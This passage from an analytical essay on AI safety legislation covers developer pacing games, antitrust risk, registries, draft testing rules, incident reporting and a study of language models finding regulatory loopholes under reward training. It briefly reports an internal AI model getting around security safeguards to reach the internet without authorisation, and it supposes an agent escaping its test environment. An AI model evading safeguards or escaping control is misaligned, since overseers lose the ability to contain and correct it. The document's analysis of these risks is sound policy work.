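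On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described further steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. The company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances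 the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones.

OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards to gain unauthorised internet access. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, adds that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

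Neither version of the game predicts that a developer will be careful while its rivals remain free to race. Either these delays hurt the companies less than the game assumes, or the companies get something in return. Amodei suggests that one possible benefit is in recruitment, as part of what he calls the "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become more interested in the practice. A reward for care has the same effect in the game as a penalty for speed, so a reward worth more than 1 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect Amodei describes but worries that candidates may cite a practice just to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which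 would give its competitors a false idea of what recruits want.

It is hard to tell how much difference the training delay made. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland (2026) notes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Anthropic did not stop its other research, and thinks the estimate may be slightly low. The two assessments are compatible, since a company can lose weeks of sales without slowing the field much. But if the delay hardly held back Anthropic's own research, it is weak evidence of whether the company would give up a decisive lead.

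The forecasters expect more from the waiting period. They estimate that if Anthropic kept to 14 days as AI did more of the research, full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the group's model to calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Amodei wants legislators to require 60 to 90 days, but even a 60-day wait would gain only about four months, because researchers could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

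Voluntary commitments also tend to be weakest when they matter most. A 14-day wait does a company little harm in a quiet month but much more when a rival is about to release a better model, and a company that made the commitment as an experiment can end it. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't. One would expect this if the value of a lead rises and falls, so that the same company is in an assurance game one month and a prisoner's dilemma the next.

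Developers' payoffs can also differ. If one gets 3 from racing against a careful rival and the other gets 5, the second will race, and the first will race too once it realises this. A single developer that is tempted enough can therefore undo a plan that all the others would have followed. The company asking for a slowdown may also be unusually well placed to withstand one. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race when Amodei proposed slowing it.

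The evidence doesn't settle whether AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, but a legislature may not need to know. An expected penalty of 1.5 makes care possible in the prisoner's dilemma, and in the assurance game it lowers the confidence each developer needs that the others will be careful from two-thirds to one-sixth. Penalties also have drawbacks that these games leave out, since regulators make mistakes and companies that fear fines may hide problems. Still, a plan with no penalty looks like the better choice only if legislators are fairly sure that every important developer would be careful once the others were.

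### Can competitors agree to slow down?

If developers would slow down together but not alone, they could sign a contract to do so. However, the same payoffs could describe two petrol stations deciding whether to keep their prices high. Each would rather undercut the other, but both would earn more if neither did than if both did. Competition law is meant to stop them from agreeing to keep prices high, because drivers benefit when they compete. The table includes only the developers' payoffs, so it can't show whether the public would gain from an agreement between them.

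On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes the case. The plaintiffs allege that the companies reached their agreement to slow down largely on 12 September, when Amodei published his first essay and leaders of the other three publicly agreed with it. They argue that slower progress makes a paid subscription less valuable.

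The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption from antitrust law. They object to an agreement that would "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". By accountability they seem to mean that companies have to answer to the market. Customers can punish a company whose product disappoints them, but a hospital hit by a cyberattack may never have been a customer of the company whose model helped the attackers. The plaintiffs have a better point about private agreements, which would leave the companies answering mainly to one another for a decision that affects everyone.

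Whether public statements of support amount to an agreement is a separate question. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead, writing before the lawsuit, explains that labs face little legal risk if each decides for itself to pause under public pressure, because there is no agreement. But he accepts Anthropic's view that a pause by one lab would achieve little.

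A formal agreement would be much riskier. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, an approach known as the rule of reason. But they condemn some kinds, typically including promises to limit output, without considering the justification. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which, if a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and other developers pause work on similar models. Each developer could instead contract separately with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead thinks this version is easier to defend, but one developer's failed test would still hold back another's product.

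Felstead argues that companies would need firm commitments, verification and consequences for defectors to change the payoffs in the game and make a pause hold, but that these same features would help a court find that there was an illegal agreement. Safety may not be an adequate defence. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding endangered the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but the prospect of years of litigation and triple damages could deter companies even from lawful cooperation.

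Amodei asked for a narrow government waiver covering some safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law allows more joint safety work than one might conclude from the argument about a waiver.

The antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies, such as prompt replies to companies asking whether a particular plan is lawful. One warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another wanted regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to prevent the risks themselves. At least one was open to an exemption.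 The Chamber, a business group, chose the experts and published no count of their answers, so their views are only a rough guide to opinion in the field.

Politicians and officials have been more hostile, though some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one, and the Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a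 ruse and proposes another structure for safety talks.

A statute would avoid much of this dispute. Felstead argues that if Congress required developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. Legislators would set the terms, and public officials could enforce them. He considers such a law the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

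### How a weak rule can make products less safe

A legislature also has to decide which companies a safety rule should cover. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model two companies that work on the same product one after the other. A generalist builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as healthcare. The game has four stages:

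1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one company, both or neither.
2. The generalist invests in the model's performance and safety, or stays out of the market.
3. The specialist sees the result and adds more of either, or stays out.
4. If both have taken part, they sell the product and share the revenue.

Each company pays for what it adds, and the cost rises with the square of the amount. In the simplest example, revenue equals the product's final performance plus its final safety, the companies split it equally, and work on performance does not change the cost of safety. A company that adds x units of safety earns 0.5x in revenue from it and pays x². Without regulation, each company's best choice is 0.25, so together they reach a safety level of 0.5.

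Now suppose the law requires the specialist to bring the product's safety up to 0.4, which is below its current level. If the generalist adds no safety, the specialist has to supply all 0.4 itself. The generalist then gets half the revenue from that safety, or 0.2, and pays nothing. Before the rule, it got 0.25 and paid 0.0625, which left it with 0.1875. It therefore stops investing in safety, and the product ends up less safe than it would have been without the rule.

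| Rule | Safety added by the generalist | Final safety | Generalist's net gain from safety | Specialist's net gain from safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Minimum of 0.4 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The specialist accepts this because it still makes a profit overall. In this example, a rule that applies only to the specialist lowers safety if the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.5. Below that range the generalist does better by investing as before, and above it the product has to be safer than it would have been without the rule.

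Laufer and colleagues prove that this can happen with other numbers too. With quadratic costs, some weak rule on the specialist will backfire whenever the cost of producing safety and performance together is low enough that each company would have invested in both without regulation. In their simulations, the problem persists even when the companies can negotiate how to split the revenue. A weak rule that covers both companies can also backfire, but a rule that covers only the generalist cannot.

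In the last row of the table, well-chosen rules for both companies double safety and leave each company better off than it was without regulation. The companies could not have achieved this by promising each other to invest more. When the specialist's turn came, it would do better to add only its usual amount, and the generalist would foresee this and break its own promise first. Laufer and colleagues call regulation a commitment device in this case, because it lets each company invest knowing that the other must do its part.

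This result supports the lesson of the two-developer game, but with a supplier and its customer instead of two rivals. It also depends on enforcement, since the model assumes strict penalties for non-compliance. If the specialist could ignore its minimum, the commitment would be no more effective than the promise.

The model leaves out people harmed by a product they didn't buy. It also assumes that companies earn more from safer products and that the specialist can only add to safety, though Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that adapting an AI model can sometimes weaken its safeguards. The exact numbers therefore shouldn't guide legislation, but the incentive seems realistic. If the testing rule applied only to companies that sell AI software to hospitals, a frontier developer could cut back on its own tests and leave its customers to make up the difference.

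### What about China?

Even a well-designed American statute would not bind Chinese developers. Suppose that in the two-developer game, a Chinese rival catches up if both American companies are careful, but not if either races, and that its catching up lowers each company's payoff by c. Mutual care now gives each company 4 − c, so restoring the assurance game takes an expected penalty of more than 1 + c. If c is greater than 2, the companies would rather both race than both be careful. People who oppose safety rules because of China are in effect claiming that c is large, for the country as well as for the companies.

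Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it depends on three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that a country can keep the lead it gains by deregulating, that regulation seriously slows innovation, and that racing ahead without safeguards makes a country more secure.

He disputes the first assumption by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. If a lead disappears that quickly, skipping safety tests gains little. But the same fact can worry people who disagree with him, because a small lead is easily lost. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and someone who expects AI to speed up its own development may think that even a few months at the right moment could be decisive.

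On innovation, Abiri cites companies that say good governance streamlines their work. He also credits environmental standards with creating the car makers Tesla and BYD. He acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. One review he cites found that their effects on competitiveness were generally small. It is uncertain whether this carries over to the AI industry, where six weeks counts as a substantial delay.

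His argument about security seems the most persuasive. Deregulation could make it easier for hostile groups to get help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and in the long run a country might win the race by deploying a system that it cannot control. Such a lead may not be worth having, so the actual harm from losing it could be much smaller than c.

Amodei accepts part of the argument about China. He opposes a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz explains that Amodei also supports other ways of holding China back, including three bills in Congress. If export controls on advanced chips slow Chinese developers, American companies lose less by being careful.

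Lifland instead concludes from the short American lead that an international agreement is probably necessary. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the lead would last. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate such an agreement. If China were determined to race, he would resume development, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

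Two governments that made such an agreement would be back in the original game, with no court able to impose a penalty. Each could still threaten to start racing again if the other broke the agreement. Suppose the value of a lead is high, so that a government gets 5 in the period when it races and the other is careful. The agreement then collapses, and the government gets only 2 in every later period. If both keep the agreement, each gets 4 in every period. A government therefore does better by keeping the agreement if it values each period more than a third as much as the one before. This condition is not demanding, but the threat works only if each side can detect a breach and expects the contest to continue afterwards. A government that believed a few months of undetected research could win the race outright would have little reason to fear the collapse of the agreement.

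## What would a safety rule written as a shared plan look like, and would it work?

A lawmaker who accepts the planning view would want every developer to know what its rivals are going to do, and when. That knowledge matters most to companies that would be careful if they were sure the others would be. Written with them in mind, the testing rule might read like this (the numbers are invented):

1. A developer that uses more than the threshold amount of computing power to train a model must run the listed cyberattack tests and send the results to the Testing Board, in the Board's format, at least 30 days before releasing the model. The Board publishes the results on the day of release.
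2. If the model reaches the danger score on any test, the developer may not release it until it has installed the safeguards listed for that score.
3. The Board publishes the threshold, tests, scores and safeguards every March and September, and each new list takes effect after 60 days. In an emergency the Board may change the list at seven days' notice, but the change lapses after 120 days unless the Board confirms it after a public consultation.
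4. The Board answers questions about the rule within ten working days and publishes its answers. A developer that follows a published answer complies with the rule.
5. A developer may replace a listed test if the Board agrees in advance that the new test is at least as informative. The Board may withdraw this option from a developer that submits misleading results.
6. Each developer must publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it will look for and limit severe risks, including those that the listed tests miss.
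7. A developer must report any serious incident or near miss to the Incident Office within seven days of discovering it. The Office passes the technical lessons to other developers without naming the company. Nobody may use a report as evidence for a penalty unless the developer knew it was false.
8. The Board may fine a developer that breaches paragraph 1 or 2 up to twice its revenue from the model. It may also fine a developer that conceals an incident.

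### Why a planner would draft it this way

The common list and format let a hospital compare scores from different companies. If each company ran its own tests, the hospital could not tell whether a score of 40% from one was better or worse than 60% from another. The draft also covers only one harm and one kind of company. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) argue in *Mapping AI Policy* that interventions are likely to work better the more precisely policymakers identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it.

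Because of the waiting period, a developer knows that no law-abiding rival can release a model the day after finishing it. Without the waiting period, a company that heard rumours of a rival's new model might cut its own tests short.

The tests are in the Board's list rather than the statute so that the Board can drop one that has stopped working. But developers could not prepare for a list that changed every week, so the Board issues ordinary revisions on two known dates a year. The emergency power is for cases such as a new kind of attack that none of the tests covers. Emergency changes expire because the Board would have little reason to use the slower procedure if it could make them permanent.

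Developers will disagree about what the rule means. One may think a small update to an old model counts as a new model, while another thinks it doesn't. Either answer might be acceptable, but developers all need to use the same one, so a single body decides and publishes it.

Paragraphs 5 and 6 assign discretion according to Shapiro's economy of trust. Developers may propose better tests, but only the Board may change the danger score.

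### Incident reports without blame

Suppose an AI agent escapes from the closed environment where its developer was testing it. Other developers need to know how it got out before their own agents do the same. To a planner, this is the main reason to require a report, and attaching blame to reports would make them less common.

Suppose the Board would fine a company 5 for an incident that the company reported, and would discover one in ten concealed incidents. A company that cares only about fines will conceal the incident unless the fine for concealment is more than 50. If there is no fine for reported incidents, any fine for concealment makes reporting the better choice.

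American aviation works on a similar principle. Since 1976, NASA has run a system through which pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes. NASA doesn't regulate them, and it removes identifying details before it shares the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, the pilots' regulator, generally won't fine a pilot or suspend a licence over an unintentional violation that the pilot reported to NASA within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and the regulator can still record that the pilot broke the rule.

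So an agency can collect candid reports without giving up its power to punish deliberate breaches. It is harder to establish whether the reports prevent accidents, because a rise in voluntary reports could mean that pilots are making more mistakes or just admitting more of them.

Confidentiality would also be harder to keep for AI. There are thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, whose engineers could often guess which company had sent a report. A company may also fear its customers or a lawsuit more than the Board. Paragraph 7 protects the report but not the underlying facts, so a hospital that discovered the facts for itself could still use them in court. A planner who wanted more reports could extend the protection, but then the hospital would lose evidence.

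If all the developers are in an assurance game and trust one another to follow the list, the Board will rarely have to fine anyone. The fines are there in case some developer is in a prisoner's dilemma, and to reassure the others that it will still be careful. A fine of twice a model's revenue makes an untested release unprofitable if the chance of having to pay is more than one-half, though a lead over rivals may be worth more than the revenue from one model.

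That chance should be high when a developer skips the tests, because releases are public and the Board knows whether it has received results. Faked results would be harder to catch, which matters because a study of American factories, *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, found that penalties worked only for chemicals that were easy to monitor.

### Hadfield's registries and regulatory markets

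*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield 2026) contains the fullest proposals of this kind for AI. Gillian Hadfield, who built the boycott model with Weingast, thinks people debating AI focus on which rules to adopt and neglect the institutions that make and apply them. In Shapiro's terms, she is designing the part of the plan that determines who will do the planning.

Her first proposal, which she made with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023, is a national registry of frontier models. Before deploying such a model in the country, a developer would have to tell the government:

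- how much computing power and data it used to train the model, and how many parameters the model has;
- what kind of data it used and where the data came from;
- what tests it ran on the model's behaviour and safety;
- what it knows about the model's capabilities and risks.

The developer would not have to pass or even run any particular test, but it would face penalties for fraud or incomplete answers. The government would keep the information confidential. Hadfield wants to make models "legible" to the state, as land registries once made property legible to tax collectors. She and her colleagues suggested an initial threshold just above the size of GPT-4, then the largest model available, and expected it to move. They based the threshold on the limit of the government's knowledge and did not claim that danger began there.

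Companies that buy access to a model would have to check that it was registered, much as employers must check that a new employee may legally work in the country. This would give developers, including foreign ones that want American customers, a commercial reason to register. If one developer disclosed a dangerous capability that others had not yet tested for, the government could suspend the registration of the affected models, and buyers would have to stop using them. Hadfield notes that software might need to check a model's registration every time a customer uses it.

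The second registry would be for autonomous agents, meaning AI systems that can turn a general instruction into a plan and carry it out. She borrows an example from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, in which someone tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The agent might sign contracts with suppliers, set prices and hire people. If it broke a contract, the supplier might not know whom to sue.

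States solved a similar problem for corporations by making each one register a name, an address and someone authorised to receive legal papers. Hadfield proposes infrastructure for registering agents, giving each a public, traceable identity linked to a person or company that answers for it, mainly so that injured people have someone to hold accountable. If legislators later decided that agents should own property and be sued in their own right, the registry would record their assets too. Anyone dealing with an agent would have to check its registration, so revoking it would quickly make the agent worthless to its owner.

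Hadfield's third proposal, developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is a regulatory market. It would work like this:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants. For example, a model must not make it easier for a terrorist group to develop a biological weapon than it already is with other tools.
2. Private companies or non-profits apply for licences as regulators. Each works out which tests and procedures would achieve the outcome.
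3. Every developer must hire one of these regulators, follow its requirements and remain in good standing with it.
4. The government checks whether the regulators are achieving the outcome, and it suspends or revokes the licences of those that are not.

The closest existing body is FINRA, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA has no competitors, whereas Hadfield wants several regulators to compete for developers' business.

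Her first reason is that governments do not know how to write detailed technical requirements for AI. Nobody else has fully worked it out either, so private investors need a reason to pay for the research. Her second reason is that governments now often leave the details to the industry, which lets companies decide how much risk the public should bear. In a regulatory market, the government would decide that and leave only the technical work to others.

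One worry is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield replies that a regulator attracts customers by being cheap and convenient, but loses them all if the government revokes its licence. She also argues that industry can influence politicians and public agencies, and concludes that private regulators are probably no more likely to be captured than public ones, and may well be less likely to be.

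Her reply depends, as she acknowledges, on the government's ability to supervise the regulators. The government can do this fairly well where failures are common and easy to count, as with self-driving car accidents. But if a regulator's methods allow one catastrophic cyberattack every ten years, the government may see no failures for nine years even though the methods are bad. There may also be too few frontier developers to sustain a real market. If a regulator has two customers and one threatens to leave, losing half its income is a more immediate concern than a distant review of its licence.

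Competition would also weaken coordination. Three regulators might use three different sets of cyberattack tests, and hospitals would again be unable to compare the results. A planner could combine the two approaches by keeping a short common list and letting licensed regulators compete to find dangers the list misses.

### Does announcing a rule change what people do?

The planner hopes that publishing a rule will alone change behaviour, because each person will expect others to follow it. This is hard to test with real laws because they usually carry penalties and some legitimacy. McAdams and Nadler (2003) removed both in an experiment with 103 undergraduates, reported in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*.

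The students played about nine rounds of a game called hawk/dove, each time with a different anonymous partner. Each player chose to insist or yield. If both yielded, they earned $1 each. If only one insisted, the one who insisted earned $2 and the other earned nothing. If both insisted, each lost $1. Each player therefore does best by choosing the opposite of what the other chooses, much like two drivers approaching a junction.

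Some groups received no suggestion. In others, a spinner, a randomly chosen student or a student who had done well in a quiz suggested which player should insist. The players knew they could ignore the suggestion. They followed it 65% of the time when it came from the spinner, 74% when it came from the randomly chosen student and 76% when it came from the student who had done well in the quiz. Without a suggestion, players made the corresponding choice 51% of the time, about what chance would produce.

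Players earn more on average by following a signal, even an arbitrary one. Two players who each insist half the time can expect 50 cents a round, while two who always follow the spinner can expect $1. In any given round, though, the player told to yield gets nothing. Even so, suggestions to yield worked as well as suggestions to insist.

The students also came to see following the signal as fair, and ignoring it as something close to grounds for complaint, even though the signal had no authority. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the fairness of opponents who followed the suggestion at 5.30 on average, and those who did not at 4.54. They especially disliked opponents who insisted when they were supposed to yield.

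McAdams and Nadler (2008), in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, then tested announcements of actual legal rules. In the first experiment, 361 adults imagined a dispute over a cat that each side believed it owned. In the second, 92 law students imagined negotiating the last term of a contract. Some participants in each experiment learned that the law favoured the other side. But no court or official would enforce the law in the cat dispute, and the parties to the contract could choose a different term.

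Each experiment had two versions. In one, both sides badly wanted to avoid a clash (in the cat dispute, the animal might be destroyed if neither gave in). The other was a prisoner's dilemma, where insisting was the better choice for each side, whatever the other did.

| Dispute | Type of game | Insisted when no law favoured either side | Insisted when the law favoured the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
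| Cat | Hawk/dove | 44% | 27% |
| Cat | Prisoner's dilemma | 66% | 64% |
| Contract | Battle of the sexes | 72% | 42% |
| Contract | Prisoner's dilemma | 90% | 78% |

The law had a clear effect in the games that involved coordination and no statistically detectable effect in the prisoner's dilemmas. The contract experiment provides good evidence that the effect differed between the two games. The cat experiment provides weaker evidence, since a difference that large would appear by chance about one time in eight (p = 0.12) even if the law worked equally well in both. Participants who said they had chosen what they deserved paid almost no attention to the law.

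An earlier experiment by Iris Bohnet and Robert Cooter, described by McAdams and Nadler, comes closer than these games to the assurance game that developers may be playing. Groups did best if everyone made the same risky choice, but they often failed to. The experimenters then added a 10% chance of a $2 penalty for the safe choice, and raised its payoff by 20 cents to keep its average value the same. Significantly more people made the choice that was best for the group. The penalty may have drawn attention to that choice, but McAdams and Nadler point out that people who dislike risk would also have avoided the penalty.

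They also describe an experiment by Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld in which groups of three could vote to impose a penalty on members who contributed nothing to a common fund. The penalty was too small to make contributing profitable, but when a majority voted for it, people contributed three times as much as when the experimenters imposed it or when there was no penalty. McAdams and Nadler suggest that a vote for the penalty signals an intention to contribute. If they are right, the Board's consultations could do more than improve the list, because each developer would hear its rivals endorse the tests in public.

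These results support the planner's draft if developers are in an assurance game. They also suggest that the list alone would do little in a prisoner's dilemma, which is why the draft includes paragraph 8. All the participants were individuals playing for small sums or imagining a dispute, so we can't use the percentages to predict how often a company with billions of dollars at stake would comply.

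### Plants that had to write their own plans

Paragraph 6 of the draft, which requires a safety framework, is a different kind of rule because it requires developers to plan but doesn't specify what the plan must contain. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer use the term "management-based regulation" for rules that direct organisations to plan towards a public goal but leave them some flexibility in how to achieve it. They contrast this with requiring a particular technology or level of performance.

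Evidence on such rules comes from factories. In the 1990s, 14 American states began to require plants that used toxic chemicals to review how they worked and set their own goals and procedures for reducing risk. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without these laws. Plants under the laws had larger decreases in the total weight of toxic chemicals they released and were more likely to take steps to reduce pollution at its source.

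*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, which covers nearly 6,500 plants, estimates that state pollution prevention programmes reduced toxic releases by 11–15%. That would be worthwhile for pollution, but a similar reduction in the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack would leave most of the danger.

A planning requirement is most attractive when the planner knows less than the companies. A research summary published by the US Environmental Protection Agency, EPA's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, describes a model in which such rules are likely to be more cost-effective than the alternatives when:

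- the regulated companies differ greatly from one another;
- the risk is hard to measure;
- ordinary regulation would require the agency to gather a great deal of information;
- nobody is sure how large the risk is.

The last three conditions fit frontier AI well, though the first is less clear because the leading developers build fairly similar products. This is a good reason to have paragraph 6, and it partly answers the complaint that the Board cannot know enough to regulate AI. The Board needs to know only enough to maintain a reasonable list, because developers must look for what the list has missed.

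But factories and AI developers may have different motives for following their own plans. A plant that discovers it is wasting an expensive solvent can save money by using less, while a developer that discovers a new danger may have to delay a valuable product. A safety framework would be more helpful to a developer that has not thought carefully about its risks than to one that has decided to accept them. If the Board cannot tell which kind of developer it is dealing with, it should not let the framework replace the common tests.

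### Thresholds that miss their target

Bennear has also studied how a sensible threshold can mislead a regulator. In Massachusetts, plants had to report their releases of a toxic chemical only if they used more than a certain amount of it. A plant whose use fell from just above the threshold to just below it could stop reporting, and its pollution would seem to have disappeared.

According to the EPA summary of Bennear's *Strategic Response to Regulatory Thresholds* (2005), up to 40% of the apparent decline in toxic releases in Massachusetts may have come from plants dropping below the thresholds. When analysts ranked plants into four groups by their reported releases, as many as 45% of the rankings may have been wrong.

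This is also a reason for some caution about the study of 31,000 plants, which relied on similar reports. If plants used less of a chemical partly to avoid writing a plan for it, some of the improvement may have appeared only in the reports. Bennear did examine whether plants under the planning laws reported fewer chemicals, so she was aware of the problem.

In the testing rule, computing power is a proxy for the ability to carry out cyberattacks. A developer could train a model just below the threshold, or find a more efficient method that produced the same abilities with half the computing power, perhaps without trying to avoid the rule. If enough models fell below the threshold, the Board's published results would show fewer and fewer dangerous releases while the actual danger grew.

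A planner could respond by adding a second trigger. Developers would run a short, cheap screening test on every model above a much lower threshold, and any model that did well would have to take the full set of tests. The Board could also test a random sample of the models just below each threshold. Both measures would cost money and burden the developers of some harmless models. The screening test would also be a proxy, and a developer could train a model to do badly on it, but hiding an ability from two different measures would be harder than hiding it from one.

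### Can language models find the gaps?

Companies have long paid lawyers to find gaps in rules, and AI could make this much cheaper. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model would find loopholes without being asked.

Liu and colleagues collected 32 real regulations with loopholes that people had found and authorities had later closed. They removed the corrections and turned each regulation into a simulation. A fairly small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was given the rules and the scoring system and generated strategies. A second model predicted each strategy's outcome and scored it. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to make high-scoring strategies more likely. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, they added a correction to the rules and continued.

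The trained model rediscovered 61.25% of the historical loopholes on average, and 90.85% of the exploits it produced matched a loophole that authorities had closed. Even after corrections, the model kept finding subtler ways around the new wording.

The untrained model found 53.75% of the loopholes when Liu and colleagues sampled the same number of strategies from it, so training was not responsible for most of this success. The model may also have remembered some of the loopholes from news reports. To check for this, the team invented 40 settings and planted loopholes in them. About two-thirds of the trained model's distinct exploits there matched a planted loophole, so memory cannot be the whole explanation.

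Simulations leave out much of the risk of using a loophole in practice, such as the chance that a judge will read the rule in light of its purpose. But the simulated regulator noticed and corrected each exploit immediately, which no real Board could do. Frontier developers also have far more capable models than the one in the study. A developer might ask its model how to serve customers sooner and learn that giving 10,000 of them early access as "research partners" does not count as a release.

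The Board can use the same technology. Liu and colleagues suggest that the exploits can be used to audit the rules, so the Board could run each draft list through the best available models before publishing it. Choosing when to publish would give the Board an advantage, but developers would have the advantage of needing to find only one gap.

Corrections never ended the search in the study, so a planner should probably not rely on them alone. The draft could also let the Board apply the rule to any arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid it. This clause makes the rule less predictable, which is a drawback on the planning view. But developers acting in good faith could use paragraph 4 to ask in advance whether the Board would object, so most of the uncertainty would fall on those that preferred not to ask.

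### Following the plan and answering to nobody

Even if all of this works, criminals could use a model to shut down a hospital by exploiting a weakness that the list does not cover. As with the earlier list of twelve tests, a developer that ran every test would have complied with the rule. Under paragraph 7, the hospital might never learn that the developer had reported the same weakness months before the attack.

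A defender of the draft can reply that the developer does answer to the Board, which can fine it and demand its results. The defender can add that the safety framework is public, so journalists can ask whether the developer followed it, and that nothing in the draft prevents the hospital from suing for negligence under ordinary tort law. Shapiro would add that a plan can include as much accountability as the planners think useful.

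These replies are fair, but they all depend on someone else. The Board may be short of staff or on friendly terms with the industry. A company can ignore a journalist's question. A court may decide that a developer that passed every official test took reasonable care. The plan would then leave the hospital with a weaker claim than it would have had without a rule.

Hadfield's proposals leave a similar gap. Under her model registry, developers would disclose a great deal to the government but nothing to the public, although she says that legislators could adopt separate transparency rules. In her regulatory market, developers answer to private regulators, who answer to the government. The people a dangerous model might harm have no formal role at any stage.

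They would have even less recourse if the Board had made the mistake. If it had kept a useless test on its list for three years, developers would have been right to follow the list, and the plan would have coordinated them as intended. The hospital could ask why nobody had replaced the test, but this draft would not require the Board to reply.

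## What would a safety rule written to confer standing look like, and would it work?

A lawmaker who accepts the accountability view would start with the hospital whose complaint nobody has to answer, and ask what it, or someone acting for it, should be able to demand. The testing rule might then read like this (most of the numbers are invented):

1. A developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development must take reasonable care to prevent its work from enabling serious cyberattacks. It must test its models for this danger and may not release one without reasonable safeguards. It owes this duty to everyone whom such an attack could foreseeably injure.
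2. Hospitals and other essential services, the developer's employees and the attorney general may ask the developer how it is meeting its duty. A named officer must answer in writing within 30 days. The officer may send secret details to the Safety Inspector alone, who then tells the person asking whether they support the answer.
3. The Inspector may halt a release for 14 days on reasonable suspicion of a breach, and only a court may extend the halt. Anyone who may ask questions under paragraph 2 may also ask the Inspector to act. An Inspector who refuses must give written reasons, which a court may review.
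4. In any dispute, the developer must prove that it took reasonable care, given what it knew or should have known at the time. A person who seeks compensation must prove that the developer's model contributed to the injury, but a court will presume this if the developer failed to keep the relevant records.
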